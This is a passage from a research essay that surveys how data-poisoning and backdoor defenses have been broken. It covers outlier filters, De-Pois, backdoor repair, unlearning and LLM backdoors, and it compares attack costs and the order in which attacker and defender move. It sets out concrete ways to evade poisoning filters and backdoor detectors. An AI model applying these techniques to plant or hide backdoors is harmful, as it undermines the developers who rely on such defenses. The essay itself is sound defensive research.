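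Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE caught 67% of the poison and the attack's success rate fell to 9%. Without the weaker, varied triggers, the success rate fell to 32.5%. Using more poison also makes the attack easier to detect, and the filters began to catch it at about 1,000 mislabeled images. Two of the filters were unreliable even against an ordinary blended trigger. At 150 poisoned images, Activation Clustering caught none of that poison and Spectral Signatures caught about half.

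### De-Pois and its critic

De-Pois is a filter meant to work against any kind of poisoning. The defender starts with a small set of trusted data, generates more examples like it, and uses them to train a second network, the critic. The critic scores each new example and rejects those that score too low. *De-Pois* (2021) reports an average accuracy above 90% against four types of poisoning attack.

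The critic is a trained neural network, so an attacker can use evasion attacks against it. Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, used one of the simplest, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. They took one step to fool the critic and another to fool the classifier behind it. When they did not have the two networks' weights, they used knowledge distillation to train copies that imitated the networks' outputs, and computed the gradients on the copies.

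When the attack used the copies, the critic rejected only 21% of the altered images. De-Pois as a whole gets an image right if the critic rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly. By that measure, De-Pois scored 27% according to the paper's results table, though the text gives about 40%. When the attack used the real weights, it scored 21%.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Anani and colleagues tested only MNIST, and for the main comparison they let each pixel change by up to 0.7. The Sabre paper's limit of 0.5 already let an attacker erase any digit, so the classifier's mistakes are unsurprising, though with the real weights De-Pois scored below 40% even at a limit of 0.3. They showed that an attacker can get strange images past the critic, but they never trained a model on those images to see whether they would do any damage.

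### Backdoors that survive removal

A defender who repairs a backdoored model usually checks that the original trigger no longer works. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) asked whether a slightly different trigger would still work. They first compared the neurons involved in the backdoor before and after repair. These neurons often behaved much the same, even when the original trigger almost never worked after repair.

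They then searched for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again on many images at once. They used PGD when they had the repaired model's weights, and random search on the model's outputs when they didn't. They tested six repair methods on CIFAR-10 models trained on data that was 10% poison. Neural Cleanse had left an average attack success rate of 57%, because it left four of the seven backdoors unchanged. The other five methods had reduced the average to between 2% and 29%. Across all six methods, the modified triggers brought the average back to between 85% and 98% with the weights, and to between 43% and 75% with queries alone. The attack also worked on two methods for repairing CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

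However, a small change that makes a model misclassify many images is an evasion attack, and evasion attacks also work on models that never had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on clean models. On CIFAR-10, an attack with access to the weights succeeded 85% of the time on clean models and 94% on repaired ones, and an attack using only queries succeeded 57% and 60% of the time. Most of what looked like a revived backdoor on CIFAR-10 could therefore have been ordinary evasion. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder data set with more classes, where the attack with access to the weights succeeded 40% of the time on clean models and 71% on repaired ones. The repair methods probably do leave part of the backdoor behind, but less than the success rates on repaired models suggest.

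Two other papers tested repaired models by training them further. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) presents a retuning attack and a version of it that needs only queries to the model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. After a defender had pruned the model with fine-pruning or a similar method called CLP, training it on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The paper's own defense resisted this retraining for much longer. But few defenses claim to withstand an attacker who can retrain the model after the defender has cleaned it.

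### Unlearning the poison

A defender who finds poison in the training data after training could retrain the model without it, but retraining a large model is expensive. Machine unlearning attempts to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. Researchers developed it partly to comply with privacy laws, and they often mention removing poison as another use.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples, to make the task as easy as possible. Some of the poison reduced overall accuracy, some made the model get a chosen input wrong, and some planted a backdoor. No method removed the effects of all three kinds.

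They also devised a test that does no harm to the model. They added random noise ξ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed the gradient g of the model's error on each original image and measured how well it lined up with the recorded noise:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the size of the noise. If the model had really forgotten the noisy images, I would average about zero, as it would for fresh noise that the model had never seen. A higher average means that the training images have left a trace. This is a sensitive test of forgetting, but a model can fail it without being dangerous.

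The poison in this study was not designed to resist unlearning, so these are failures on standard tests, not adaptive breaks. Results elsewhere are mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, reports that their success varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) studied the harder and more realistic case in which the defender has found only some of the poison. Retraining fails in that case because the remaining poison plants the backdoor again. They report that their method removes triggers better than the one it was based on and lowers the model's accuracy by 1.41 percentage points, compared with 5.68 for the earlier method. These results call for caution because they come from the method's own developers.

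### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together. In each round, a server sends them the current model, each device computes an update from its own data, and the server averages the updates. An attacker who controls a few devices can send arbitrary updates. The main defense, robust aggregation, replaces the average with a statistic such as the median, which a few extreme updates can't move far.

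Tan and Shokri cite three papers from 2017 and 2018 that proposed robust aggregation rules, and two that found the rules' guarantees insufficient (El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018; Baruch and colleagues, 2019). Fang and colleagues (2020) and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) later published more attacks on robust aggregation. Tan and Shokri's two attack papers for three defense papers is a much higher ratio than the four attack papers for more than 70 defenses in the survey by Cinà and colleagues. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that breaks are more common in federated learning.

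This may be because an attacker in federated learning receives the current model every round and can choose his update directly instead of looking for data that will produce it. If an update has no effect, he can try another in the next round. In these respects he is more like an evasion attacker than like someone who poisons a data set once and waits for the victim to train on it. The counts below leave out federated learning because the attacker sends model updates, which need not come from any data.

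### How many have fallen

The table lists the attacks by year. A defense is in the narrow count if an adaptive attack defeated it under the defense's own threat model. The last column gives the number of defenses each paper adds to that count.

| Year | Attack | Defenses that failed | What the attacker knew or controlled | Poison used | Result | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Koh and colleagues | 5 of 5 outlier filters | Clean data, test set and training procedure; could only add data | 3% | Error rose from 3% to 24% (Enron) and from 12% to 29% (IMDB) | 5 |
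| 2019 | Tan and Shokri | Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, Neural Cleanse pruning (3 of 3) | Controlled training | 5% | Success rate of 74–97% after filtering; pruning ruined accuracy | 1 |
| 2022 | Anani and colleagues | De-Pois (1 of 1) | Outputs or weights of the critic and classifier | No training on poison; pixel changes up to 0.7 | Critic caught 21% | 0 |
| 2022 | Qi and colleagues | Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn, SPECTRE (4 of 4) | How the filters work; could only add data | 150 mislabeled images plus 150 or 300 correctly labeled | Success rate of 62–97.5% after filtering | 4 |
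| 2024 | Zhu and colleagues | 6 image and 2 CLIP repair methods (8 of 8) | Changed the trigger after repair, using weights or queries | 10% in the image tests | Average success rate back to 43–98% on CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| 2024 | Pawelczyk and colleagues | 8 unlearning methods, each on at least one attack | Attacks not adapted to unlearning | A small share of the data | No method removed every kind of poison | 0 |
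| 2026 | *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* | Fine-pruning and CLP | Retrained the model after repair | 50 examples | High success rate returned | 0 |

The narrow count is 10 and the broad count is 28. The broad count adds De-Pois, seven of the repair methods attacked by Zhu and colleagues (Neural Cleanse is already in the narrow count), the eight unlearning methods, fine-pruning and CLP. De-Pois came closest to being included in the narrow count, which would be 11 if getting past the critic counted as a break.

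The survey by Cinà and colleagues includes eight broken defenses, at least one of which, Neural Cleanse, is already in the table. The survey could therefore add at most seven more, which would bring the broad count to at most 35 and the narrow count to at most 17. Neither count includes benchmarks that run standard attacks on many defenses, or protective poisons such as Fawkes, which people add to their own photographs to disrupt face recognition.

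Even 35 is probably too low for the broad count, because researchers who propose a new attack often report that it evades several defenses without calling this a break. Qi and colleagues cite five papers besides Tan and Shokri's in which attackers who control training hide a backdoor's internal signs. Standard attacks can also defeat a defense that nobody was trying to break, as four backdoors did when they passed unchanged through Neural Cleanse in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

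Most of the broken test-time defenses fell to adaptive attacks under their own threat models. By that standard, ten poisoning defenses have been broken, compared with more than thirty test-time defenses. A looser standard raises the poisoning count to about the same level, but applying it to test-time defenses as well would add many of the models whose accuracy dropped under AutoAttack.

A smaller number of proposed poisoning defenses doesn't explain the gap either. Five of the ten defenses in the narrow count are backdoor defenses, about 3% of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. Thirty broken test-time defenses would be about 14% of the 211 that Carlini and colleagues confirmed. These percentages are rough because the two sets of papers were compiled differently, but that probably doesn't account for such a large difference.

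Nine of the ten defenses in the narrow count are data filters that look for outliers. The tenth, Neural Cleanse, acts on a trained model, as most backdoor defenses do. None of the ten is a certified defense.

### How often serious attempts succeed

Attackers broke all ten poisoning defenses in the narrow count and 30 of the 32 test-time defenses in the three large studies. Taken at face value, this would mean that poisoning defenses are just as fragile as test-time defenses and that few people have tried to break them.

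However, the evasion figure comes from studies that included unbroken defenses, while the poisoning figure comes from papers that each present a successful attack on a few related defenses. A team that failed to break a poisoning defense would have had little to publish, so nobody would know about the attempt. If there were one such failure for every defense in the narrow count, the true success rate would be 50%.

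Even the papers that broke defenses contain a few failures. Tan and Shokri tried pruning on four combinations of network and data set. On two of them, pruning could not remove even an ordinary backdoor without ruining the model, so they left those two out of their evaluation of the attack. Koh and colleagues found their attacks less effective on two data sets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of photographs of dogs and fish. Earlier work had produced partial guarantees for the L2 and slab filters on both.

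## What it costs to attack a poisoning defense

Attacking a poisoning defense usually takes more computation than attacking a test-time defense, because the attacker has to solve a different mathematical problem. This could explain why so few researchers have tried to break poisoning defenses.

### Two optimization problems

An evasion attacker has an image x with true label y and a trained network F with weights θ. He looks for a small change δ that makes the network's error L as large as possible:

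max over δ of L(F(x + δ, θ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Because the weights are constants, each step of PGD needs only one pass forward through the network and one backward.

Now suppose he wants the car maker's classifier to mistake the stop sign at the end of his street for a speed limit sign, and can only alter training data. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this problem as

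min over Δ of L(F(xₜ, θ(Δ)), y_adv)

where θ(Δ) = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Here xₜ is a photograph of that stop sign, y_adv is the label "speed limit," and Δ is the set of small changes he makes to a few of the N training images. The second line describes the car maker's training run. The problem is bilevel because the weights in the first line depend on the solution to the second.

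To improve the poison by following a gradient, the attacker needs

∂L/∂Δ = (∂L/∂θ) · (∂θ/∂Δ)

The first factor is an ordinary gradient. The second describes how the finished weights would change if one pixel of one poisoned image changed. Training produces those weights in a long series of small steps, each starting where the last one ended, so the attacker has to trace the pixel's effect through all of them. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of steps at about 100,000 in its setting. Numerical errors build up along the way. Even an exact answer would apply to only one training run, and the attacker doesn't know the victim network's random starting weights or the order of its training images.

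Attackers can solve the bilevel problem for linear classifiers, but they don't always need to. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) placed mislabeled points where the examples of another class were densest. Their attack required no retraining, and on small digit and photograph tasks it did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks, or more.

In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues built a poisoning attack that traced the gradient back through 60 to 200 training steps. It worked on simple models but failed on deep networks, and they concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do. Huang and colleagues later poisoned deep networks with a different approximation, so the earlier failure came at least partly from a weakness in the attack.

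### Cheaper approximations

The earliest shortcut avoids predicting the training run at all. Shafahi and colleagues proposed it, under the name feature collision, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). The attacker takes an ordinary speed-limit photograph x_b and alters it until a trained network's internal representation of it, φ(x), nearly matches that of the target stop sign:

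min over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(xₜ)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

The second term keeps the image looking like a speed limit sign, so its label remains correct. When the victim trains on the image, the classifier learns to label that region of representations, which also contains the stop sign, "speed limit." Because φ is fixed, computing the poison is about as simple as computing an evasion attack. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the victim's network.

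Feature collision is well suited to attacking victims who fine-tune, or adjust an existing network on new data, because fine-tuning leaves the network's representations mostly unchanged. If the victim trains from scratch, the representations change and the collision usually disappears. Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. On ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, feature collision succeeded in only 1.25% of trials.

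Huang and colleagues instead looked two training steps ahead:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀, Xₚ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁, Xₚ)

Xₚ ← Xₚ − β∇L_adv(θ₂)

The first two lines simulate the victim's training on data that include the poisoned images Xₚ. In the third line, the attacker changes the poisoned images in the way that most reduces his own loss, L_adv, after those two steps. Two steps can approximate 100,000 because, under mild conditions, the approximation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps included. Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training, and regularly restarted them from new random weights, to keep the poison from fitting just one network.

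MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Making 500 poisoned images took about six GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) with a small network. Geiping and colleagues calculated that the whole procedure takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, they estimated it would take more than 500 GPU-days.

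Their own attack, gradient matching, is far cheaper. If the attacker could put the stop sign in the training data with the label "speed limit," training would push the weights in the direction he wants. A clean-label attacker can't do that, but he can look for poisoned images that push the weights in nearly the same direction. He minimizes

B(Δ) = 1 − cos( ∇L(xₜ, y_adv), Σ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ) )

where both gradients are with respect to the weights, and the sum covers only the poisoned images. B is zero when the two directions coincide. The attacker computes everything on one trained network whose weights stay fixed. The method therefore relies on the two directions staying aligned as the victim's weights change. Geiping and colleagues had no proof that they would, but in the training run they measured, the alignment stayed positive throughout.

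Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Poisoning ImageNet with gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours, about one three-thousandth of the estimate for MetaPoison. The attacker could download a trained network instead of training one.

### The price of a trial

However easy the poison is to make, a researcher still has to train a model to find out whether it works. The table gives an illustrative comparison, in which a gradient pass means running one image forward and backward through the network. The figures for targeted poisoning follow Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 procedure, with 10 target images, 8 random seeds per target and 40 epochs per training run.

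| What the researcher runs | Calculation | Gradient passes |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, 100 PGD steps | 1,000 images × 100 steps | 100,000 |
| Evasion, 1,000 PGD steps | 1,000 images × 1,000 steps | 1 million |
| One CIFAR-10 training run | 50,000 images × 40 epochs | 2 million |
| Backdoor attack, 8 seeds | 8 training runs | 16 million |
| Targeted poisoning, 10 targets and 8 seeds | 80 training runs | 160 million |

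The test of targeted poisoning takes 1,600 times as much computation as the shorter evasion test and 160 times as much as the longer one. Retraining accounts for almost all of it. With gradient matching, making the poison for all ten targets adds about 10 million passes (500 images × 250 steps × 8 restarts × 10 targets), although each takes more computation than an ordinary pass.

Testing a backdoor attack takes less compute than testing a targeted poisoning attack, because the researcher can try the trigger on thousands of test images with a single trained model. In targeted poisoning, each new target needs its own poisoned data set and training runs.

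Evasion attacks can take more compute than poisoning attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on k-Winners-Take-All used about two million gradients per image, as many as an entire CIFAR-10 training run in the table. On 1,000 images it would need two billion, over twelve times as many as the targeted poisoning test. But those attackers could work on a few images and see within a few steps whether the loss was changing, while a poisoner has to wait for most of a training run to learn as much.

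Waiting matters because attackers rarely succeed with their first idea. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, Carlini said that one of his first two ideas usually works against an image classifier, but that he needs more in less familiar areas. If his best five or ten ideas fail, he doesn't expect to find one that works. Trying ten ideas takes 1 million gradient passes for the shorter evasion test and 1.6 billion for targeted poisoning, based on the table's figures.

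Chance also affects the results of poisoning attacks more than those of test-time attacks. The same poisoned data set can work in one training run and fail in the next, and some target images are much easier to attack than others. Geiping and colleagues used Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models for customers, to train five models on a poisoned copy of ImageNet. One model ranked the attacker's label first, while the other four only ranked it in their top five.

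With 10 targets and 8 seeds, the standard error of a poisoning attack's success rate was sometimes above 12 percentage points. An evasion test on 1,000 images has a standard error of less than 2 points. A researcher might therefore miss an improvement from 50% to 60% in a poisoning attack that would be noticeable in an evasion attack. Reducing the standard error from 12 points to 2 would take about 36 times as many targets and 36 times as much training.

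The researcher also has to run the defense in every trial. A filter such as Spectral Signatures requires one training run before filtering and another after, which doubles the 160 million passes to 320 million. Optimizing the poison directly against the filter is even harder, because the attacker would have to predict the first training run, the images the filter would remove, and the second training run.

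Defenses that inspect finished models vary enormously in how long they take to run. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) timed eight of them in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. One of these, Neural Cleanse, searches for a trigger in every class, so it takes longer when there are more classes. It took about six minutes per model on CIFAR-10, 73 minutes on a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, and more than a day on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Checking 80 traffic-sign models would take about four days of computing. The detector Yu and colleagues propose takes about a millisecond per model.

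### What researchers have spent

In the same interview, Carlini said that attacking an image classifier takes almost no computation. Running PGD for 1,000 steps takes a minute or two on a model of reasonable size. Searching for a string of text that attacks a language model takes an hour or two, because an attacker can't change words gradually the way they can change pixels. Carlini gave no times for poisoning, but he distinguished two kinds. Adding mislabeled examples needs no optimization, and a few hundred images were enough to poison models like CLIP. Clean-label poisoning is much harder, because the attacker has to optimize images that still look correctly labeled.

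Yu and colleagues' study shows how much work an adaptive test of a backdoor defense can take. Their detector examines only the last layer of a network, where a backdoor tends to leave unusual weights for the attacker's chosen class. They tried two ways to evade it. In the first, the attacker adds a penalty during training that keeps each class's last-layer weights close to the average. In the second, the attacker takes the last layer from a clean model, freezes it, and trains the rest of the network on poisoned data.

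The detector caught 97% of the backdoored models in the main benchmark. With the penalty, it caught 65% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on traffic signs; with the frozen layer, it caught 11.7% and 2.5%, respectively. The frozen layer also lowered the backdoors' success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and the models' ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3. This is a serious failure because the threat model lets the attacker control training, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the detector can easily evade it.

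Yu and colleagues trained 240 backdoored models for these tests, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that number covers each attack or both together. They trained CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs and traffic-sign models for 50, so 240 models split equally between the two datasets would need roughly 800 million gradient passes, five times the compute of the targeted poisoning test in the table. Yet they trained all their models, more than 5,000, on a desktop processor and two consumer graphics cards. At most a tenth of their backdoored models were for adaptive attacks. They clearly had enough compute for adaptive testing, and one simple idea was enough to evade the detector.

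The costs are on a different scale when the victim is a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the data set, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text. The largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poison it needed was about 43 times smaller.

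The finding makes poisoning look cheap for an attacker, who only has to get a fixed number of documents into the training data while the victim pays for the training. A researcher who wants to demonstrate the attack has to supply the documents and pay for the training too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest model needed about 2 × 10²² operations, or some 14,000 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Repeating that for 10 targets and 8 seeds would take over a million hours, so hardly anyone could test a defense on models of this size the way Geiping and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10.

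The same finding could also make research cheaper. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely depends on scale, researchers can learn something about large models from experiments on small ones. By the same rule of thumb, the smallest model cost about a thousandth as much to train. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which is cheaper still. But these experiments measured only how much poison an attack needs, so a defense that works on a small model might still fail on a large one.

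### Where cost explains the missing breaks

If the effort required were the main obstacle, researchers would have broken the defenses that take little effort to attack and left the others alone. The narrow count partly fits this. Nine of its ten defenses were broken with fairly little effort, since Koh and colleagues worked with linear models and Qi and colleagues with fixed trigger patterns. None of the ten was designed to stop clean-label targeted poisoning of deep networks, which takes the most effort to test.

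*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) presents a defense that discards a training image if most of its nearest neighbors in the network's representations have a different label. This makes sense against feature collision, which places a speed limit sign among stop signs in those representations. But feature collision rarely worked on networks trained from scratch. MetaPoison, the first attack that worked on them, came out the following year, so testing the defense on such networks in 2019 would have required inventing a new attack.

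Geiping and colleagues argue that many filters suit only weak attacks of this sort. They tested a filter that removes outliers on training data containing 2,000 poisoned images. When it removed 500 images, 248 were poisoned. Poison appears to have made up 40% of the class being filtered, so removing 500 images at random would have caught about 200. Gradient matching evaded the filter almost completely, even though the attack hadn't been adapted to it. The filter was generic, however, so the result doesn't show that Deep k-NN would fail.

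The evidence on clean-label defenses is thin because nobody has published a reliable count of how many exist or how many have faced a serious attack. Their absence from the narrow count may only mean that few exist. The computation needed for attacks also doesn't explain the timing well. Gradient matching greatly reduced that computation for clean-label attacks in 2020, so if it had been the only obstacle, a series of breaks should have followed. Retraining still took a lot of computation, though, and the survey by Cinà and colleagues still listed more scalable attacks among the field's open challenges.

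The work and compute needed for an attack don't explain well why fewer backdoor defenses than test-time defenses have been publicly broken. A simple backdoor needs no optimization, and many adaptive versions need only a different choice of trigger, labels or training loss. Testing these attacks requires training models, but small image models take so little compute that Yu and colleagues could train thousands on two consumer graphics cards.

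Backdoor defenses also account for many of the missing breaks. If researchers had broken them at roughly the same rate as test-time defenses, the narrow count would include about 26 of them instead of five. The computation an attack requires can't explain much of that difference, except where the defense itself is slow to run or the victim is a very large model.

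## Who moves second, and what the attacker may be assumed to know

An evasion attacker works against a finished, defended classifier, whereas a poisoner may have to post photographs before the car maker that trains on them has chosen a defense. If moving second is a large advantage, poisoning defenses could survive more attacks than test-time defenses even if they are no better designed.

### What the second mover gains

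Let V(p, d) be the success rate of poison p against defense d. An attacker who moves first has to expect the defender to pick whatever works best against his poison. An attacker who moves second can pick the best poison against her defense. The most he can guarantee by moving first is never more than what he gets by moving second:

max over p of [ min over d of V(p, d) ] ≤ min over d of [ max over p of V(p, d) ]

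For any poison p\* and any defense d\*, the attacker's worst result with p\* is at most V(p\*, d\*), and his best result against d\* is at least V(p\*, d\*). So the attacker's worst result with any poison is no higher than his best result against any defense, even when both sides choose as well as they can.

The difference can be as large as possible. Suppose the attacker can either cluster the poisoned images or scatter them, and the defender can filter out either isolated images or near-duplicates. The success rates below are invented.

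| | Filter for isolated images | Filter for near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered poison | 100% | 0% |
| Scattered poison | 0% | 100% |

If the defender commits to a filter first, the attacker clusters or scatters his poison to evade whichever one she chose. He succeeds every time, and a researcher would report that both filters are completely broken. If the attacker commits first and the defender can see what he did, she picks the filter his poison wasn't designed to evade, so he always fails and the same two filters look perfect.

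If neither side knows the other's choice, each does best by tossing a coin, and the attack succeeds half the time. The defender can announce that she is tossing a coin, as long as she keeps the result secret. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind, the order of moves doesn't matter if both sides can randomize and neither sees the other's result. Acting later therefore helps only if it lets one side see the other's choice.

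The order of moves also doesn't matter if one defense stops every poison, as running both filters would in this example, or if one poison beats every defense. The second case has occurred in practice. The attacks by Koh and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, which account for nine of the ten defenses in the narrow count, did serious damage even against the best filter they faced. Choosing second would have helped the defender in those cases only if she had a better defense than those nine.

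### Whether the poisoner really goes first

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini gave two main reasons why attack is easier than defense. The attacker needs to find only one flaw, and he goes second. Carlini said he would find it hard to write an attack that works against every possible defense, but he only has to beat one particular defense, which he can spend six months studying. He then named poisoning as a possible exception. Someone who puts malicious text online hoping a language model will train on it has to upload it first, and the developer can then apply any filter she likes. He said defense might then be "a little bit easier than the attack," but that it was hard to say.

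Several of the researchers who developed gradient matching have given a reason to doubt that moving second helps the defender much. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) distinguish poisons the defender can notice from those she can't. If a poison reduces overall accuracy, she sees that her model performs badly and can change the training until it improves. A targeted poison or a backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, so she has nothing to react to.

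They write the contest over a targeted poison as

min over x_p of max over Δ of L(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p + Δ))

Here x_t is the stop sign at the end of the attacker's street, y_t is the label "speed limit," and L is the model's error when that false label counts as correct. The attacker changes the training data by x_p to make L small, and the defender then changes the same data by Δ to make L large. If she knew which stop sign he had chosen, she could work out his poison and subtract it by setting Δ = −x_p. She doesn't know, so she has to choose a Δ that works on average across all the signs he might have chosen.

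In the two-filter game, the defender moves second but can't tell which poison is in her data. If she always runs the same filter and the attacker knows which one, he succeeds every time, even though he moves first. Choosing the filter by coin toss limits his success rate to 50%.

The attacker may well know the defense, because a defense that works tends to stay in use. Suppose the car maker collects new photographs every year and runs the same published filter on them. Anyone who posts photographs after the first year can read about the filter beforehand, so the car maker has moved first against them. It keeps the advantage of moving second only against poison that was already online when it chose the filter.

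A backdoor attacker can also act after the defender, choosing which trigger to show the model once the defender has filtered the data, trained the model and perhaps repaired it. Qi et al. and Zhu et al. both exploited this by using a different trigger at test time than in training. An attacker who poisons a model to get one fixed photograph wrong has no trigger to change after training.

### Photographs that poison face recognition

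The best evidence that going second can be decisive comes from poisons that people use to protect themselves. Fawkes is a free program that slightly alters people's photographs before they post them. If a company collects the altered photographs and trains a face recognition system on them, the system is supposed to associate the person with the alterations and then fail to recognize that person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, appeared in January 2021. In poisoning terms, the person is the attacker and the company is the defender, even though the company threatens the person's privacy.

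In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested how well these tools hold up when the company responds to them. They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity altered all the pictures that the company would collect, and the company's system tried to identify that person in unaltered pictures by finding the most similar face in its collection. They repeated this with 20 celebrities. A standard model called WebFace misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and people who used one of the tools between 55% and 77% of the time.

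Both tools are available to anyone, so the company can use them too. Radiya-Dixit and her colleagues ran them on the pictures of half the celebrities and fine-tuned WebFace to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. The resulting model recognized people who had used the tools as well as it recognized anyone else. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a summary of the study, reports an error rate of 5% to 8% for the model. The team also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. The detector found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered.

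Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that training a facial recognition model to resist poisoned pictures is much easier than adversarial training against evasion. An evasion attacker computes a new attack against the defended model, but a poisoning attacker can't change the pictures the company already has.

A company that has never heard of Fawkes might defeat it just by waiting for a better model. Fawkes and LowKey both compute adversarial examples against known face recognition models, in the hope that the same alterations will fool the company's model too. The original Fawkes seriously affected only WebFace, the model it was built to fool. An April 2021 update fooled its target model every time and also worked on three other standard models, but it failed on a newer model called MagFace and on a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey fooled MagFace but not the fine-tuned CLIP.

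These failures are weaker evidence about future models than they seem, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. They show that the tools can fail on models their developers didn't target. A separate test on ImageNet gives more direct evidence about later models. Adversarial examples computed against four leading models from 2015 worked well on other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

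People who had posted pictures altered by the old version of Fawkes couldn't protect themselves by switching to the new one. When half of a person's pictures were altered by the old version and half by the new, the model that the new version had always fooled was wrong only 6% of the time.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in rounds. In each round people post new pictures, and the company can train on everything it has collected. Once it finds a method that resists the poison in the old pictures, it doesn't need to train on any later ones, because a system trained on someone's face at 20 can still recognize them at 30. The poison has to work against every future method, each of which only has to defeat old poison. They conclude that there can't be an arms race in which better poisons keep restoring people's privacy.

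A tool could make adaptation harder by altering each person's pictures in a secret, random way, so that training on one person's alterations doesn't help with another's. Nobody had built such a tool at the time of the study, and the company could still wait for a better model even if someone did. It was already too late for most people because they had unaltered pictures online, and even one greatly weakened the protection.

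The experiments somewhat favored the company, since the pictures were clean and well labeled and only one person used the tool at a time, but they also favored that person, who had altered every picture. I don't think the main result depends on either advantage.

The result doesn't carry over completely to malicious poisoning. Someone hiding from face recognition needs the poison to work for years on every system anyone builds, but an attacker who poisons a street-sign classifier may need it to work only once, because the car maker can't undo a crash by retraining. The car maker also needs pictures of new signs and roads, so it can't ignore all recent data. And the face recognition company could adapt because it had a copy of the poisoning tool, whereas a criminal is unlikely to publish his tool.

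Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many test-time defenses, both worked on this study. They defeated a poisoning attack, so the study did not add to the list of broken poisoning defenses.

Artists now use similar tools against image generators. Glaze alters a painting so that a generator fine-tuned on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade alters images so that a generator trained on them confuses one subject with another. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that simple steps such as upscaling the images before training got around Glaze and two similar tools, and confirmed this by asking people to judge the generated pictures. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a detector that recognized Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove much of the alteration.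 As with Fawkes, the trainer had the finished images and could practice on a public tool.

### What the attacker may know

The order of moves matters less in research than in practice. When researchers run an adaptive attack on a poisoning defense, they assume the attacker knows how the defense works, so the attacker has the second mover's information despite moving first. A defense that is hard to beat in practice could therefore still be easy to break in a paper, unless its threat model rules out that knowledge.

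For test-time defenses, there is a natural upper limit on what the attacker knows. Someone who has the weights and the code knows everything except the outcome of any random draws. Poisoning has no limit that everyone accepts. The attacker might have any of the following:

| What the attacker has | What he can do with it | When this is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| The defense algorithm | Design poison that the defense treats as normal | The defender uses a published method |
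| The architecture and training settings | Train a surrogate that closely resembles the victim's model | The victim uses a standard network |
| The clean training data | Calculate the effect of the poison more accurately | The data set is public |
| The random seed | Predict the victim's starting weights and the order of the data | Almost never |
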